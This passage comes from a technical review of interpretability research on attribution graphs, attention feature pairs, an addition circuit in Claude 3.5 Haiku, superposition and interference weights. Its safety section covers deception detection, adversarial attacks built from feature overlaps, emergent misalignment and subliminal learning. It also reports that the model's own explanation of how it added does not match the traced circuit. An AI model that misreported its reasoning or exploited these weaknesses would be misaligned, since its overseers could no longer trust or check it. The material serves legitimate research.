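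The first term covers direct edges, the second covers routes with one feature in between, and so on. Suppose a source provides 10% of a target's input directly. Another 40% comes from an intermediate feature, which gets half of its own input from the source. The source's total influence is then 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3, three times its direct influence. Because the calculation uses absolute sizes, it does not show whether the source strengthens or weakens the target.

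This estimate of a feature's influence on the output predicted the effect of removing the feature much better than the feature's activation strength or its direct edge to the output did. A feature with a weak direct effect can still strongly affect the output if it activates features with strong direct effects.

### By changing where attention goes

So far, the attention shares have been fixed numbers. In a real model, they depend on the features at both tokens. The token that is gathering information supplies the query, and each token it could read from supplies a key. Kamath and colleagues write each token's activation as a sum of features and multiply out the attention score:

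score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (dᵢ · W dⱼ) + remaining terms

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i at the query token, bⱼ is the strength of feature j at the key token, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. The remaining terms involve constants and the part of the activation that the SAE did not reconstruct. Liu and Deng used the same kind of product to compare features from their weights alone, whereas Kamath and colleagues also included the features' strengths on a particular prompt.

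A query-side feature and a key-side feature affect the attention score jointly, because their strengths multiply. Suppose the query-side feature has strength 2, the key-side feature has strength 3, and the weight between them is 0.5. Together they add 3 to the score. Halving either strength reduces this to 1.5, and removing either feature reduces it to 0. A query-side feature can redirect attention only if the available tokens differ in the features it matches, because raising every token's score by the same amount would not change the attention shares.

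A token's share of attention also depends on the other tokens' scores. The model exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total. If three tokens have scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first receives about 79% of the attention. If the second token's score rises to 2, the first token's share falls to about 47%, although its own score hasn't changed. Kamath and colleagues can list the feature pairs that contribute to each score, but they have no automatic way to find which pairs mattered most in determining the shares.

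In one example, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph, which treated attention as fixed, showed that features for "Sally" at the earlier token promoted "Sally" in the output, but not why the model attended to that token.

The feature pairs explain in two steps why the model repeated "Sally" after the second "Aunt". At the token "Sally", features for first names matched features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the previous token, and the heads involved copied to "Sally" the information that it followed "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", some heads then attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the feature for names of aunts and uncles from the key side of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for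 aunts instead.

To get this result, the researchers had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. They suspect that heads in later layers compensate when an earlier head stops attending to a token. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions. Removing a feature's effect on one head may therefore make little difference, even if that head normally contributes to the answer.

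Several feature pairs can act at once. In a version of the Aunt Mary Sue text that stops after the second "Mary", a feature for "Mary" matched a feature for the token after "Mary". Separately, features for names of aunts and uncles matched each other. Pairs that mixed the two groups, such as "Mary" with names of aunts and uncles, contributed little.

An experiment with questions about the colour of bananas shows how much a feature's effect can depend on the feature it is paired with. The model answered yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features that led to the answer received strong inputs from the "banana" token. These inputs differed somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that explained the opposite answers.

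Features for yellow at the query token matched banana features in one set of attention heads, which activated features for plausible properties. When the query token had features for red instead, these matched banana features in a different set of heads, which activated features for statements that don't fit together. On the yellow prompt, the researchers strengthened one red feature and inhibited one yellow feature in the queries of these heads. Attention shifted from the first set to the second, and the answer changed from yes to no. The label "banana" would have been accurate throughout, but no one could have predicted from it which answer the banana features would support.

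Attention can also be explained without adding up individual pairs. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for groups of dimensions that handle one property. For each query, they choose one key that matches it on that property and another that doesn't, while keeping the other properties the same. They average the products of queries and keys separately for the matching and non-matching cases, then subtract one average from the other. The difference should reflect only the chosen property.

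The group tested this on small attention heads that had to match two artificial properties. When a head had enough dimensions for both, the method recovered the number of dimensions for each. Swapping both properties between two tokens moved all the attention from one token to the other. When a head had too few dimensions, it stored the properties in superposition, and they interacted. The group also applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and found readable groups of dimensions, including some for categories of items. But researchers have to choose the property in advance, and the model may not divide its information in the same way.

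### How many pairs there are

The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, which form (3 × 10⁷)², or 9 × 10¹⁴, ordered pairs. The layers determine which feature in a pair can affect the other, but about half of the ordered pairs run from an earlier feature to a later one or lie within a single layer. Checking every ordered pair at one per second would take about 28 million years.

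A single prompt involves far fewer pairs of features. With 235 features active at one token, there are 235 × 234 / 2 = 27,495 unordered pairs. A prompt of 20 tokens would have about 4,700 active features and 11 million pairs. Roughly half of these pairs could have an edge, since the source must be in an earlier layer and cannot be at a later token. This fits Ameisen and colleagues' statement that a graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Researchers therefore keep only the most influential parts of the graph.

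These counts leave out features' effects on where attention goes. If 235 features were available at each token, one head would have up to 235² = 55,225 feature pairs for a single query token and key token. A ten-token prompt has 55 combinations of query and key tokens, counting each token's attention to itself, which gives about 3 million feature pairs per head. Most pairs will contribute little, but researchers have to calculate the contributions to find the pairs that matter.

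Some recent work makes this more manageable. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users generate graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include attention features, which the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University developed. For each attention feature, it lists the query-side and key-side features that contributed most to the attention.

Another option is to change the model. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), researchers trained the small model GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse. The resulting model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs than the original to account for 90% of the attribution. This makes the modified model easier to study, but a graph of it doesn't necessarily describe how the original worked.

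### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test of these methods because researchers can try every input in a small range. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 problems of the form a + b with both numbers from 0 to 99, and recorded each feature's strength at the equals sign. They plotted each feature's results on a grid, with a along one side and b along the other, so the plot shows every problem in this range on which the feature fires. A feature for one of the two numbers produces horizontal or vertical lines, while a feature for the sum produces diagonal ones.

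For 36 + 59, the attribution graph shows two main groups of paths working in parallel:

| | Ones digit | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Features for the inputs | ends in 6; ends in 9 | near 30; near 59 |
| Lookup features | ending in 6 + ending in 9 | near 36 + near 60 |
| Features for the sum | ends in 5 | near 92 |

Attention carries information about both numbers to the equals sign, where lookup features respond to particular combinations of inputs, much as people memorise that 6 + 9 makes 15. The results of the two groups then combine. If the magnitude path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, 95 is the only possibility that ends in 5. Almost no features represent the complete answer until the last few layers.

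When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens. But the attribution graph contained the same parallel paths as before.

### Why the model needs lookup features

A simpler circuit would have a feature that reads both numbers and fires whenever their sum is, say, 5. Ameisen and colleagues proved that no feature can do this in one step. Suppose a feature's input consists of a contribution u(x) from the first number, a contribution v(y) from the second and a constant c:

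h(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + c

The feature fires when h is above a threshold, θ. A general feature for a sum of 5 would have to fire on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Adding its inputs in these two cases gives

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = u(1) + v(4) + u(2) + v(3) + 2c = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

If both terms on the left are above θ, their total is above 2θ. The terms on the right have the same total, so at least one of them must also be above θ. The feature therefore fires on 1 + 3, which is 4, or on 2 + 4, which is 6. The researchers call this the parallelogram constraint, and it applies regardless of the model's size or length of training.

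Using two steps solves the problem. A lookup feature for 1 + 4 can receive an input of 1 from "first number is 1" and another input of 1 from "second number is 4". With a threshold of 1.5, it fires only when both are present. Another lookup feature can do the same for 2 + 3. A later feature that fires when either lookup feature is active can then detect a sum of 5 without also firing on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4.

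The virtual weights match this arrangement. After Ameisen and colleagues restricted them to features active on at least ten of the 10,000 problems, most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for saying a number that ends in 5 receive input from lookup features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

The proof assumes that attention patterns do not change with the numbers. But attention scores multiply features from two tokens, so a head could compare numbers in a way that a simple sum cannot. Kamath and colleagues found an example when they asked the model whether 18 + 5 = 23. At "23", a feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5 matched a feature for "5", and this match directed the same heads that had checked the banana's colour. They found no clear evidence that the model worked out the sum before comparing it with 23.

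### Testing the addition circuit

To test the graph for 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues inhibited groups of features by setting them to the negative of their original strengths. Inhibiting the features for numbers ending in 6 weakened the lookup feature for 6 + 9 and the features for a sum ending in 5, but left the magnitude path mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same pattern, inhibiting the features for numbers ending in 9 would have given a last digit of 2, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

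Inhibiting the magnitude features instead weakened the features for the approximate sum and left the ones-digit path largely unaffected. When the researchers inhibited the lookup feature for 6 + 9, the model spread its predictions over a range of about five numbers. The predictions were still about the right size but no longer had a clear last digit.

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits in a wide range of other models. Altering the units circuit changed only the units digit of the answer. The division in Haiku is less regular, because its second path represents the approximate size of the sum rather than a particular digit.

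Even with addition, Ameisen and colleagues made mistakes when they labelled features from ordinary texts. They first thought that the lookup feature for 6 + 9 was a feature for sums ending in 5, because of the numbers that followed it. The texts fit both labels, but the lookup feature should fire only when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, which is true of 100 of the 10,000 problems. A feature for all sums ending in 5 should fire on 1,000, including 7 + 8. The grid of problems makes the difference obvious, but no such grid exists for most subjects. Ameisen and colleagues expect similar confusion to be worse among the many features related to refusing requests.

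### One lookup feature in different settings

The 6 + 9 feature also fires on texts that contain no written addition. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The model predicted that the measurement would end at minute 45. The feature also fires in academic citations. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which the model can calculate by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began.

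In the citation example, the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with one for 9 + 9, and the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Suppressing the original feature had only a weak direct effect on the output, but it affected the features for the sum strongly enough to change the prediction. A description of the feature based only on the tokens it directly promotes would have missed most of its effect here.

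In other cases, the result of an addition is only an intermediate step. When the model has to work out (4 + 5) × 3, features for 4 + 5 directly promote "9" as the next token, which would be wrong. They also activate features that use 9 in the multiplication and lead to 27. Features for the type of expression favour the second route, and without them the 4 + 5 features would push the model towards writing 9.

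## Connections that exist only because features share space

When a model has more features than dimensions, such as five features in a plane, it has to give them overlapping directions. This overlap creates virtual weights between unrelated features.

### Five features in two dimensions

Each of the five features has an arrow of length 1, and the arrows are spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. An active feature adds its arrow, scaled by its strength, to the activation. A feature's readout is the inner product of the activation and the feature's arrow, minus a threshold of 0.31, and the feature counts as active if the readout is positive. The inner product of two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for arrows two places apart.

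Suppose only feature 1 is active, with strength 1. Its inner product is 1, well above the threshold. Its neighbours, features 2 and 5, have inner products of 0.309, which the threshold just cancels, and features 3 and 4 have inner products of −0.809. The reading is therefore correct, with feature 1 on and the rest off.

Suppose features 1 and 3 are both active with strength 1, and feature 2, which lies between them, is inactive. Features 1 and 3 each get 1 from their own arrow and −0.81 from the other's, for a total of 0.19. This is below the threshold, so both appear to be inactive. Feature 2 gets 0.31 from each of them, for a total of 0.62, so it appears to be active. Arrows 1 and 3 add up to an arrow of length 0.62 in the same direction as arrow 2. Feature 2 alone would produce the same activation at that strength, so no later layer could distinguish the two cases.

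Five of the ten possible pairs consist of arrows two places apart and fail in this way. These failures do little damage if features are rarely active. If each feature is active on 5% of tokens, independently of the others, exactly one is active on about 20% of tokens, and a failing pair occurs by itself on only about 1%. If each is active on 1% of tokens, a failing pair occurs by itself on only about 0.05%. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) gives the general rule that the chance of two features being active together falls with the square of how often each one is active.

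Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that small networks can learn by themselves to represent more features than they have dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, they trained networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. When all five were equally important and each was active 5% of the time, the network arranged them in a regular pentagon and learned a small threshold to filter out the noise from their overlap.

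The example assumes that features occur independently. If two features usually occur together, an overlap between them can strengthen both readings when both are present. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that overlap acts like noise when features are rare and only weakly correlated, but some networks arrange correlated features so that they reinforce each other.

### How overlap produces unwanted weights

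Suppose the network in the plane has to copy each feature to its own output. Ideally, each feature would connect to its own output with a weight of 1 and to the other outputs with a weight of 0. The actual weights are the inner products of the arrows. Of the 25 weights, 5 are 1, 10 are 0.31 and 10 are −0.81. The weights between different features exist only because five arrows cannot all be at right angles in a plane. The task does not involve suppression, but a researcher who saw the weight of −0.81 from feature 1 to feature 3 could mistakenly conclude that feature 1 suppresses feature 3. Training cannot set that weight to zero without moving an arrow, which would change other weights too.

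Virtual weights in a language model are inner products too, so even a perfect dictionary would contain unwanted connections. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) called these connections interference weights and studied them in a network that copies 100 features, each active 2% of the time, through 20 dimensions. Copying requires only 100 of the 10,000 weights between features and outputs.

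The group then trained the same network again from a different random start and compared the two sets of weights. The weights that copying requires were clearly positive in both networks. The remaining weights were unrelated between the two networks, which suggests that they were accidents of how each network arranged its features. Bricken and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they compared the connections from features to output tokens in two small language models.

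Researchers can't filter out interference just by ignoring small weights, because interference weights are not always small. In the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, had meaningful and apparently accidental weights of similar size. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap with a harder task, in which each output depends on a few of 128 features that the network has to compress into 16 dimensions. They generated the task so that only about 200 of the 16,384 weights are needed, and many of these were no larger than the unneeded ones.

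### Two definitions of interference

Olah and colleagues consider two ways to define interference. One compares each weight with an ideal weight, the one the model would have if its features did not have to share dimensions:

observed weight = ideal weight + interference

The other definition depends on what the weight does for the model. Researchers remove the weight and measure the change in the model's loss:

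ΔL = loss without the weight − loss with it

If ΔL is positive, the weight helps and counts as real. If it is zero or negative, the weight is interference.

These definitions can disagree. Suppose the ideal weight is 0.6 and the observed weight is 0.45. Compared with the ideal, the observed weight contains −0.15 of interference. But if removing the weight raises the loss, the whole weight is real under the definition based on loss. That definition is easier to apply to a trained model, because nobody knows a language model's ideal weights. However, it requires a separate test for every weight, which is impractical for dictionaries with millions of features. Olah and colleagues worry that interpretability will eventually need billions of features.

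Before 2026, the evidence from language models was indirect. Ameisen and colleagues looked at a feature that makes their 18-layer research model name a game, and found that many of its largest virtual weights led to features with no clear relation to games. They then examined all the connections of 1,000 features over about 150 million tokens. A significant proportion of even the largest positive weights, the top one in a million, joined features that never fired together. Such a weight probably never affects the model. They considered this suggestive but not conclusive, since the sample might have missed the few tokens on which a connection matters.

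### A language model small enough to check

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a transformer in which they could test individual virtual weights directly. It has one layer, a residual stream of 256 numbers, four attention heads, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, then calculated every virtual weight between the 5,120 inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions in the text), the features and the output tokens.

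| Connection | Calculation | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input to output token | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Input to feature | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Feature to output token | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Input to output token through attention | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Input to feature through attention | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Input to input, controlling attention | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |

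The virtual weights total about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters. They cannot all vary independently, because they are products of the same parameters. For example, about 2.1 million parameters determine all 16.8 million direct weights from one token to another. Changing a parameter to improve one of these weights usually alters many others, so training can only find a good compromise.

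This compromise affects how the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the name of a neurotransmitter. After the token "IN", the correct next token is "E". The model adds up scores from three routes. The direct route from the input gives its highest score to "Mrs", attention to "ely", and the MLP to "ATION". The model still predicts "E" correctly because it is the only token that scores fairly well on all three.

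The largest weight from "IN" in the direct route promotes the token "utions". This token never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight can only make predictions worse. Both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens, so a badly learned feature cannot explain it. Turner and colleagues believe this is the first interference weight identified in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the training loss.

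### Effectiveness and helpfulness

A large weight may have almost no effect if the model never considers its target a likely next token. To measure how much a weight matters, Turner and colleagues define its effectiveness as an estimate of how much the output probabilities would change without it:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Varₚ(a)

Here a is the list of the weight's contributions to the scores of all the output tokens, and Varₚ is the variance of these contributions, weighted by the model's probabilities p. For a weight w that leads directly to one output token, the formula becomes

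effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the strength of the source and p is the probability of that output token. Suppose the source is a token, so that s = 1 when it is present. A weight of 2 to an output token with a probability of 0.00001 has an effectiveness of about 0.00002 at such a position. A weight of 0.5 to an output token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of about 0.026, which is 1,300 times as much. This is why "utions" matters so little in practice. Its weight is the largest from "IN", but its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from the same token.

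Effectiveness does not show whether a weight improves the predictions. For this, the group measured helpfulness, which is the average increase in the loss after removing the weight. It is the same as ΔL in the earlier toy model. For a direct weight to one output token, the change at a single position is

Δℓ = ln(1 − p(1 − e⁻ˢʷ)) + sw, if that token is the correct one

and the same without the final sw if it is not. With w = 0.5, s = 1 and p = 0.3, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.37 when the token is correct and lowers it by 0.13 when it is wrong. If the token is correct 30% of the time, the average is about +0.024 and the weight is helpful. If it is correct 20% of the time, the average is about −0.026 and the weight is harmful. Its effectiveness is 0.026 in both cases.

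Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so the group needed about a billion tokens of text to estimate the averages reliably. Estimating effectiveness takes much less compute, because one pass through the text gives an estimate for every weight.

Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness removes "utions" from the top of the list and puts "T" first and "E" second. The other leading tokens are also plausible endings in capital letters. Sorting makes little difference for some features, such as one for Chinese text whose large weights to pieces of Chinese characters are also among the most helpful. In other cases, sorting is not enough. A feature that fires on the ends of French words has large, harmful weights to Arabic-script tokens. Sorting moves these tokens down the list but leaves other harmful weights mixed with helpful ones.

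Effectiveness can also correct a misleading account of when a feature fires, such as one based only on its largest positive weights. One feature fires on new lines in lists of code declarations, but its largest positive weights from the input come from positions in the text. These weights barely matter, because an opposite contribution through attention cancels most of them. The most effective weights are negative ones from other whitespace tokens. The feature receives information through attention that the text is a suitable kind of code, and the negative weights stop it from firing on spaces and tabs there.

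Turner and colleagues measured 1,111 weights from across the whole model, chosen to cover the full range of effectiveness. The most effective weights were all helpful, those in the middle were a mixture of helpful and harmful, and the least effective had almost no influence on the loss. Within each of the six types of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

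### How many weights the model needs

If most virtual weights are interference, removing them might leave a network small enough to understand. Turner and colleagues removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. Removing 45% had almost no effect. Removing 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, which means the model gave the correct token about 1% less probability on average. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 nats. Removing the smallest weights first worked far worse.

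These losses are small, but removing 85% of the virtual weights still leaves about 50 million, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When the group kept only 1% of the virtual weights, which is close to the original model's parameter count, the model performed much worse.

Measurements of helpfulness also suggest that the network cannot become very small. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect. Keeping every helpful weight would mean keeping about 158 million. Some of these averages may be positive by chance, but counting only the statistically clear cases still leaves tens of percent.

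The model can lose 70% of its weights with so little harm because most of the helpful ones help very little. Turner and colleagues ranked the sampled weights from most to least helpful and added up the positive values. The top 2.43% of the sample provided 90% of the total, and the top 13.6% provided 99%. In the whole model, those shares would be about 8 million and 45 million weights.

The lower estimate is encouraging, since 8 million weights is less than three times the size of the original model. But it depends on only about 189 weights in the sample. It also assumes that the weights' individual contributions will add up when researchers remove many others together. And 90% may not be enough, because a rare behaviour contributes little to the average loss and could depend on weights in the remaining 10%.

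Turner and colleagues doubt that a better way of ranking weights would help much. They suspect that the tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units, and that describing the same model in different units might take far fewer connections. For example, a few connections between parts of speech might replace thousands between individual words. Another approach is to train models with mostly zero weights from the start, as *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) does.

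A result from another toy model suggests that better rankings may be possible. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the network with 128 features in 16 dimensions and trained a score for each weight. At each training step, their method keeps a different number of the highest-scoring weights and adjusts the scores to reduce the resulting loss. It found the important weights far better than the less compute-intensive measures that Olah and colleagues had tested. Arora and colleagues also object that removing one weight at a time ignores how weights interact. If two weights cancel each other, removing either one may increase the loss, while removing both changes nothing. The estimates for the one-layer transformer rely on removing weights one at a time, so a method that chooses weights together might find a smaller set.

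### Cheaper estimates for large models

In a large model, researchers cannot test every weight, but they can check whether two features are ever active together. Ameisen and colleagues used two scores based on this. The expected residual attribution (ERA) of a connection from source s to target t is

ERA(s→t) = E[aₛ × 1(aₜ > 0)] × V(s→t)

where V is the virtual weight, aₛ and aₜ are the strengths of the two features, and E is the average over all tokens. The term 1(aₜ > 0) is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. A second score, the target-weighted version (TWERA), gives more importance to tokens on which the target fires strongly:

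TWERA(s→t) = E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ] × V(s→t)

Suppose the source fires with strength 4 on two of ten tokens. The target fires with strength 3 on one of those tokens and with strength 1 on a token where the source is off. The virtual weight is 0.5. The average in the ERA formula is 4/10 = 0.4, so ERA is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. For TWERA, E[aₛaₜ] is 12/10 = 1.2 and E[aₜ] is 4/10 = 0.4. Their ratio is 3, so TWERA is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If two other features have a virtual weight of 5 but never fire together, both scores are 0.

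When Ameisen and colleagues sorted the connections of the game-naming feature by TWERA, many more of them made sense. The list kept related features, including one for ultimate frisbee, and dropped many unrelated ones. But some connections with extremely small virtual weights also received high scores because their features often fired together. TWERA therefore removes interference but also changes which remaining connections look important.

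ERA and TWERA both miss a feature that always silences its target. Suppose the target receives an input of 3 from other features and fires whenever its total input is positive. The source has strength 4 and a virtual weight of −2 to the target, so it contributes −8, which brings the total to −5 and keeps the target off. If this happens every time the source is active, the two features never fire together, so both scores are 0 and the connection looks unused, even though it is the only thing keeping the target off.

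Ameisen and colleagues describe this kind of silencing in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for declining to answer switch off when the model recognises a person or can answer a question. A filter that relied on features firing together could discard the connections that do the silencing.

Turner and colleagues avoid the problem by recalculating the target without the connection. In the example, removing −8 from the total of −5 leaves 3, so the target would have fired with strength 3 and the connection's effect is −3 instead of 0. This requires a separate calculation for each connection whenever its source is active, and they say their measures do not scale well to the largest models, except for weights that lead directly to the output. Apart from such corrections, they found that effectiveness and expected attribution give quite similar results.

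### Whether interference matters for safety

Olah and colleagues suggest that researchers may be able to ignore interference weights when they study alignment, which is whether a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Training does not favour these weights, because they leave the loss unchanged or increase it. If a model had learned to deceive people, the connections behind this ability would presumably have formed because they helped in training, so researchers could look for them among the real weights. Olah and colleagues think this is quite likely but are not fully convinced. They say that whether anyone can analyse a whole model from its weights may depend on whether they are right.

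The one-layer transformer gives some support to this view. In the random sample, the total benefit from helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm from harmful ones, so harmful weights have much less influence on ordinary text than the weights that training favours.

However, this evidence concerns averages over ordinary text, and safety often depends on rare situations. A weight that had no effect on a billion tokens could still matter on an unusual prompt. Helpfulness here also measures only how well a model predicts text, so a helpful connection can still contribute to unwanted behaviour.

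An attacker can make rare situations common by choosing inputs that combine many small overlaps. Suppose 100 features are active with strength 0.2, and each has an overlap of 0.02 with a target feature. If all the overlaps have the same sign, they add 100 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.4 to the target, which exceeds the threshold of 0.31 from the pentagon example. If the signs are random, the total is typically only about 0.04. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that a threshold protects a model only while total interference stays within limits, and that the mathematical guarantees for recovering features assume random conditions rather than deliberate attacks.

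Experiments confirm that attacks can work this way. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, vulnerability to small changes in the input more than tripled as superposition formed. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) calculated the best attack on simple classifiers from the overlaps between their features. A standard attack algorithm found almost the same changes without access to this calculation, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. When separately trained classifiers arranged their features in similar ways, up to 98% of attacks on one also worked on another, compared with 5% when the arrangements differed. Stevinson and colleagues also saw the predicted patterns in image classifiers, but they did not test language models. They note that attacks can succeed without superposition.

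Olah and colleagues acknowledge the possible link with such attacks, and they propose separating the two kinds of weight so that researchers can consider interference when it is relevant. A harder problem for the proposal is that overlap may also influence what a model learns. If two features overlap, training that strengthens one can also strengthen the other. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to explain why training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as poor health advice, can make a model behave badly in general. In several open models, features linked to such training data were closer than features linked to other data to the features for harmful behaviour. Removing the training examples nearest to the harmful features reduced the bad behaviour by 34.5%, much more than removing examples at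 random did.

This result may not involve accidental overlap, because bad health advice and other harmful behaviour are related in meaning, and a model might place their features close together for that reason. The case for accidental effects is stronger in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), which studies how a model can acquire a preference from another model's outputs without direct training on it. The researchers left the preferred token, such as "seven", out of the training loss. Other tokens' scores still rose more the closer their output directions were to that of "seven" (rank correlation 0.44). In another test, the researchers produced the preference by adding probability to these neighbouring tokens, without changing the direction for the preferred token itself.

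## When the effects of features add up and when they do not

Researchers usually find out what a feature does by removing or steering it alone. Arora and colleagues objected to testing weights one at a time because weights interact, and the objection applies to features too. If removing feature A lowers the score of the right answer by 1 and removing feature B lowers it by 2, removing both may lower it by 3, but it may also lower it by 1 or 10. A list of single effects explains the model's answer only if the effects roughly add up. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), a study of steering with one feature at a time, still listed how features combine or interfere as an open challenge. Several groups have since measured this.

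### Why a linear decoder does not settle the question

An SAE's decoder adds up the features' contributions to the activation, but their effects on the output may not add, because the later layers are nonlinear. Suppose a neuron in the next layer outputs only the part of its input that exceeds 1. Feature A supplies 0.6 and feature B supplies 0.7. Neither has any effect alone, but together they supply 1.3, and the neuron outputs 0.3. If other features already supply 2, the neuron is on in every case and the two effects add exactly. The same two features can therefore interact on one prompt and not on another. Attention can also make features interact, because it multiplies features from two tokens.

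Most neurons seem to receive input from many features at once. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures this in a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that rebuilds the activations of several layers from one set of features. On average, the feature with the largest input to a neuron supplied only about 30% of the total. Keeping only this feature for each neuron and token in the middle layer retained about 10% of the performance of the full reconstruction.

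They then trained crosscoders with a penalty on the inputs from all the other features, and the largest feature alone retained 63%. So some of the mixing comes from how researchers train dictionaries. A stronger penalty left the features about as easy to label but halved the performance of the full reconstruction in that layer. The penalty also treats every smaller input as an interaction, even though a neuron that stays on may just add its inputs.

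### Measuring what single effects leave out

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested whether the effects of features add up. For each prompt, they took the 16 SAE features that were most active at one token in one layer. They removed a random subset of these features and left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the SAE had failed to rebuild. Then they ran the remaining layers and recorded one number, such as how much higher the model scored the right name than a wrong one.

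Sixteen features have 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible subsets. Ma and colleagues sampled 384 per prompt, keeping each feature with a probability of one half. They used 256 of the subsets to fit an additive model, which has a constant and one effect for each feature, and tested it on the other 128. The first-order residual is the share of the variation that such a model leaves unexplained:

residual = mean squared error of the best additive model / variance of the response

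Suppose there are only two features, and the response is 0 with neither, 1 with either one and 3 with both. The pair adds 1 beyond the sum of the single effects. The best additive model spreads this extra amount over all four cases by giving each feature an effect of 1.5:

| Features kept | Response | Best additive prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| A only | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
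| B only | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Both | 3 | 2.75 | 0.25 |

Every squared error is 0.0625 and the variance of the responses is 1.1875, so the additive model leaves 0.0625 / 1.1875, or about 5%, of the variation unexplained. An interaction that matters can still produce a residual this small. If the language model refused a request only when the response was above 2.8, the additive model would predict that it never refuses. A researcher who had tested each feature only on its own would be further off, expecting the pair to give a response of 2 instead of 3.

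The direction of the error also depends on the starting activation. Adding both features to an activation that has neither raises the response by more than the sum of their separate effects, which looks like reinforcement. But removing either feature from the complete activation lowers the response by 2, and removing both lowers it by 3 instead of 4, so the same interaction looks like redundancy.

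### How well single effects predict subsets

Ma and colleagues ran their main tests on Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. The six behaviours they tested included copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject, recalling a fact and comparing two numbers. In the layers they chose for the main comparison, the median residual ranged from 1.5% to 8.2%.

Single effects predicted the order of the subsets by size of response very well, with an average correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual order, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Adding a term for each of the 120 pairs of features raised the average to 0.996 and improved the correlation in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. The improvement came not just from having more terms, since 120 randomly chosen three-way terms predicted the order less well than the pair terms in every combination.

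A good ranking of subsets of features can still include mistakes about individual subsets. On average, the additive model was wrong 9% of the time about whether removing a subset would raise or lower the response. Including pairs of features reduced this to 5%.

The results also support the use of SAE features as units. Researchers can describe the same 16 contributions with 16 other patterns that span the same space and have the same total. If the effects add up only because the later layers are nearly linear, those patterns should work equally well. Ma and colleagues generated such patterns by random rotation, and the SAE features had a lower median residual in all 18 comparisons. For verb agreement in Mistral, the median residual was 2.2% for the features and 12% for the rotated patterns. The difference was sometimes tiny, such as 6.5% versus 6.6% for comparing numbers in Mistral. Random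 rotations are also a fairly weak comparison, because each one mixes all the features together.

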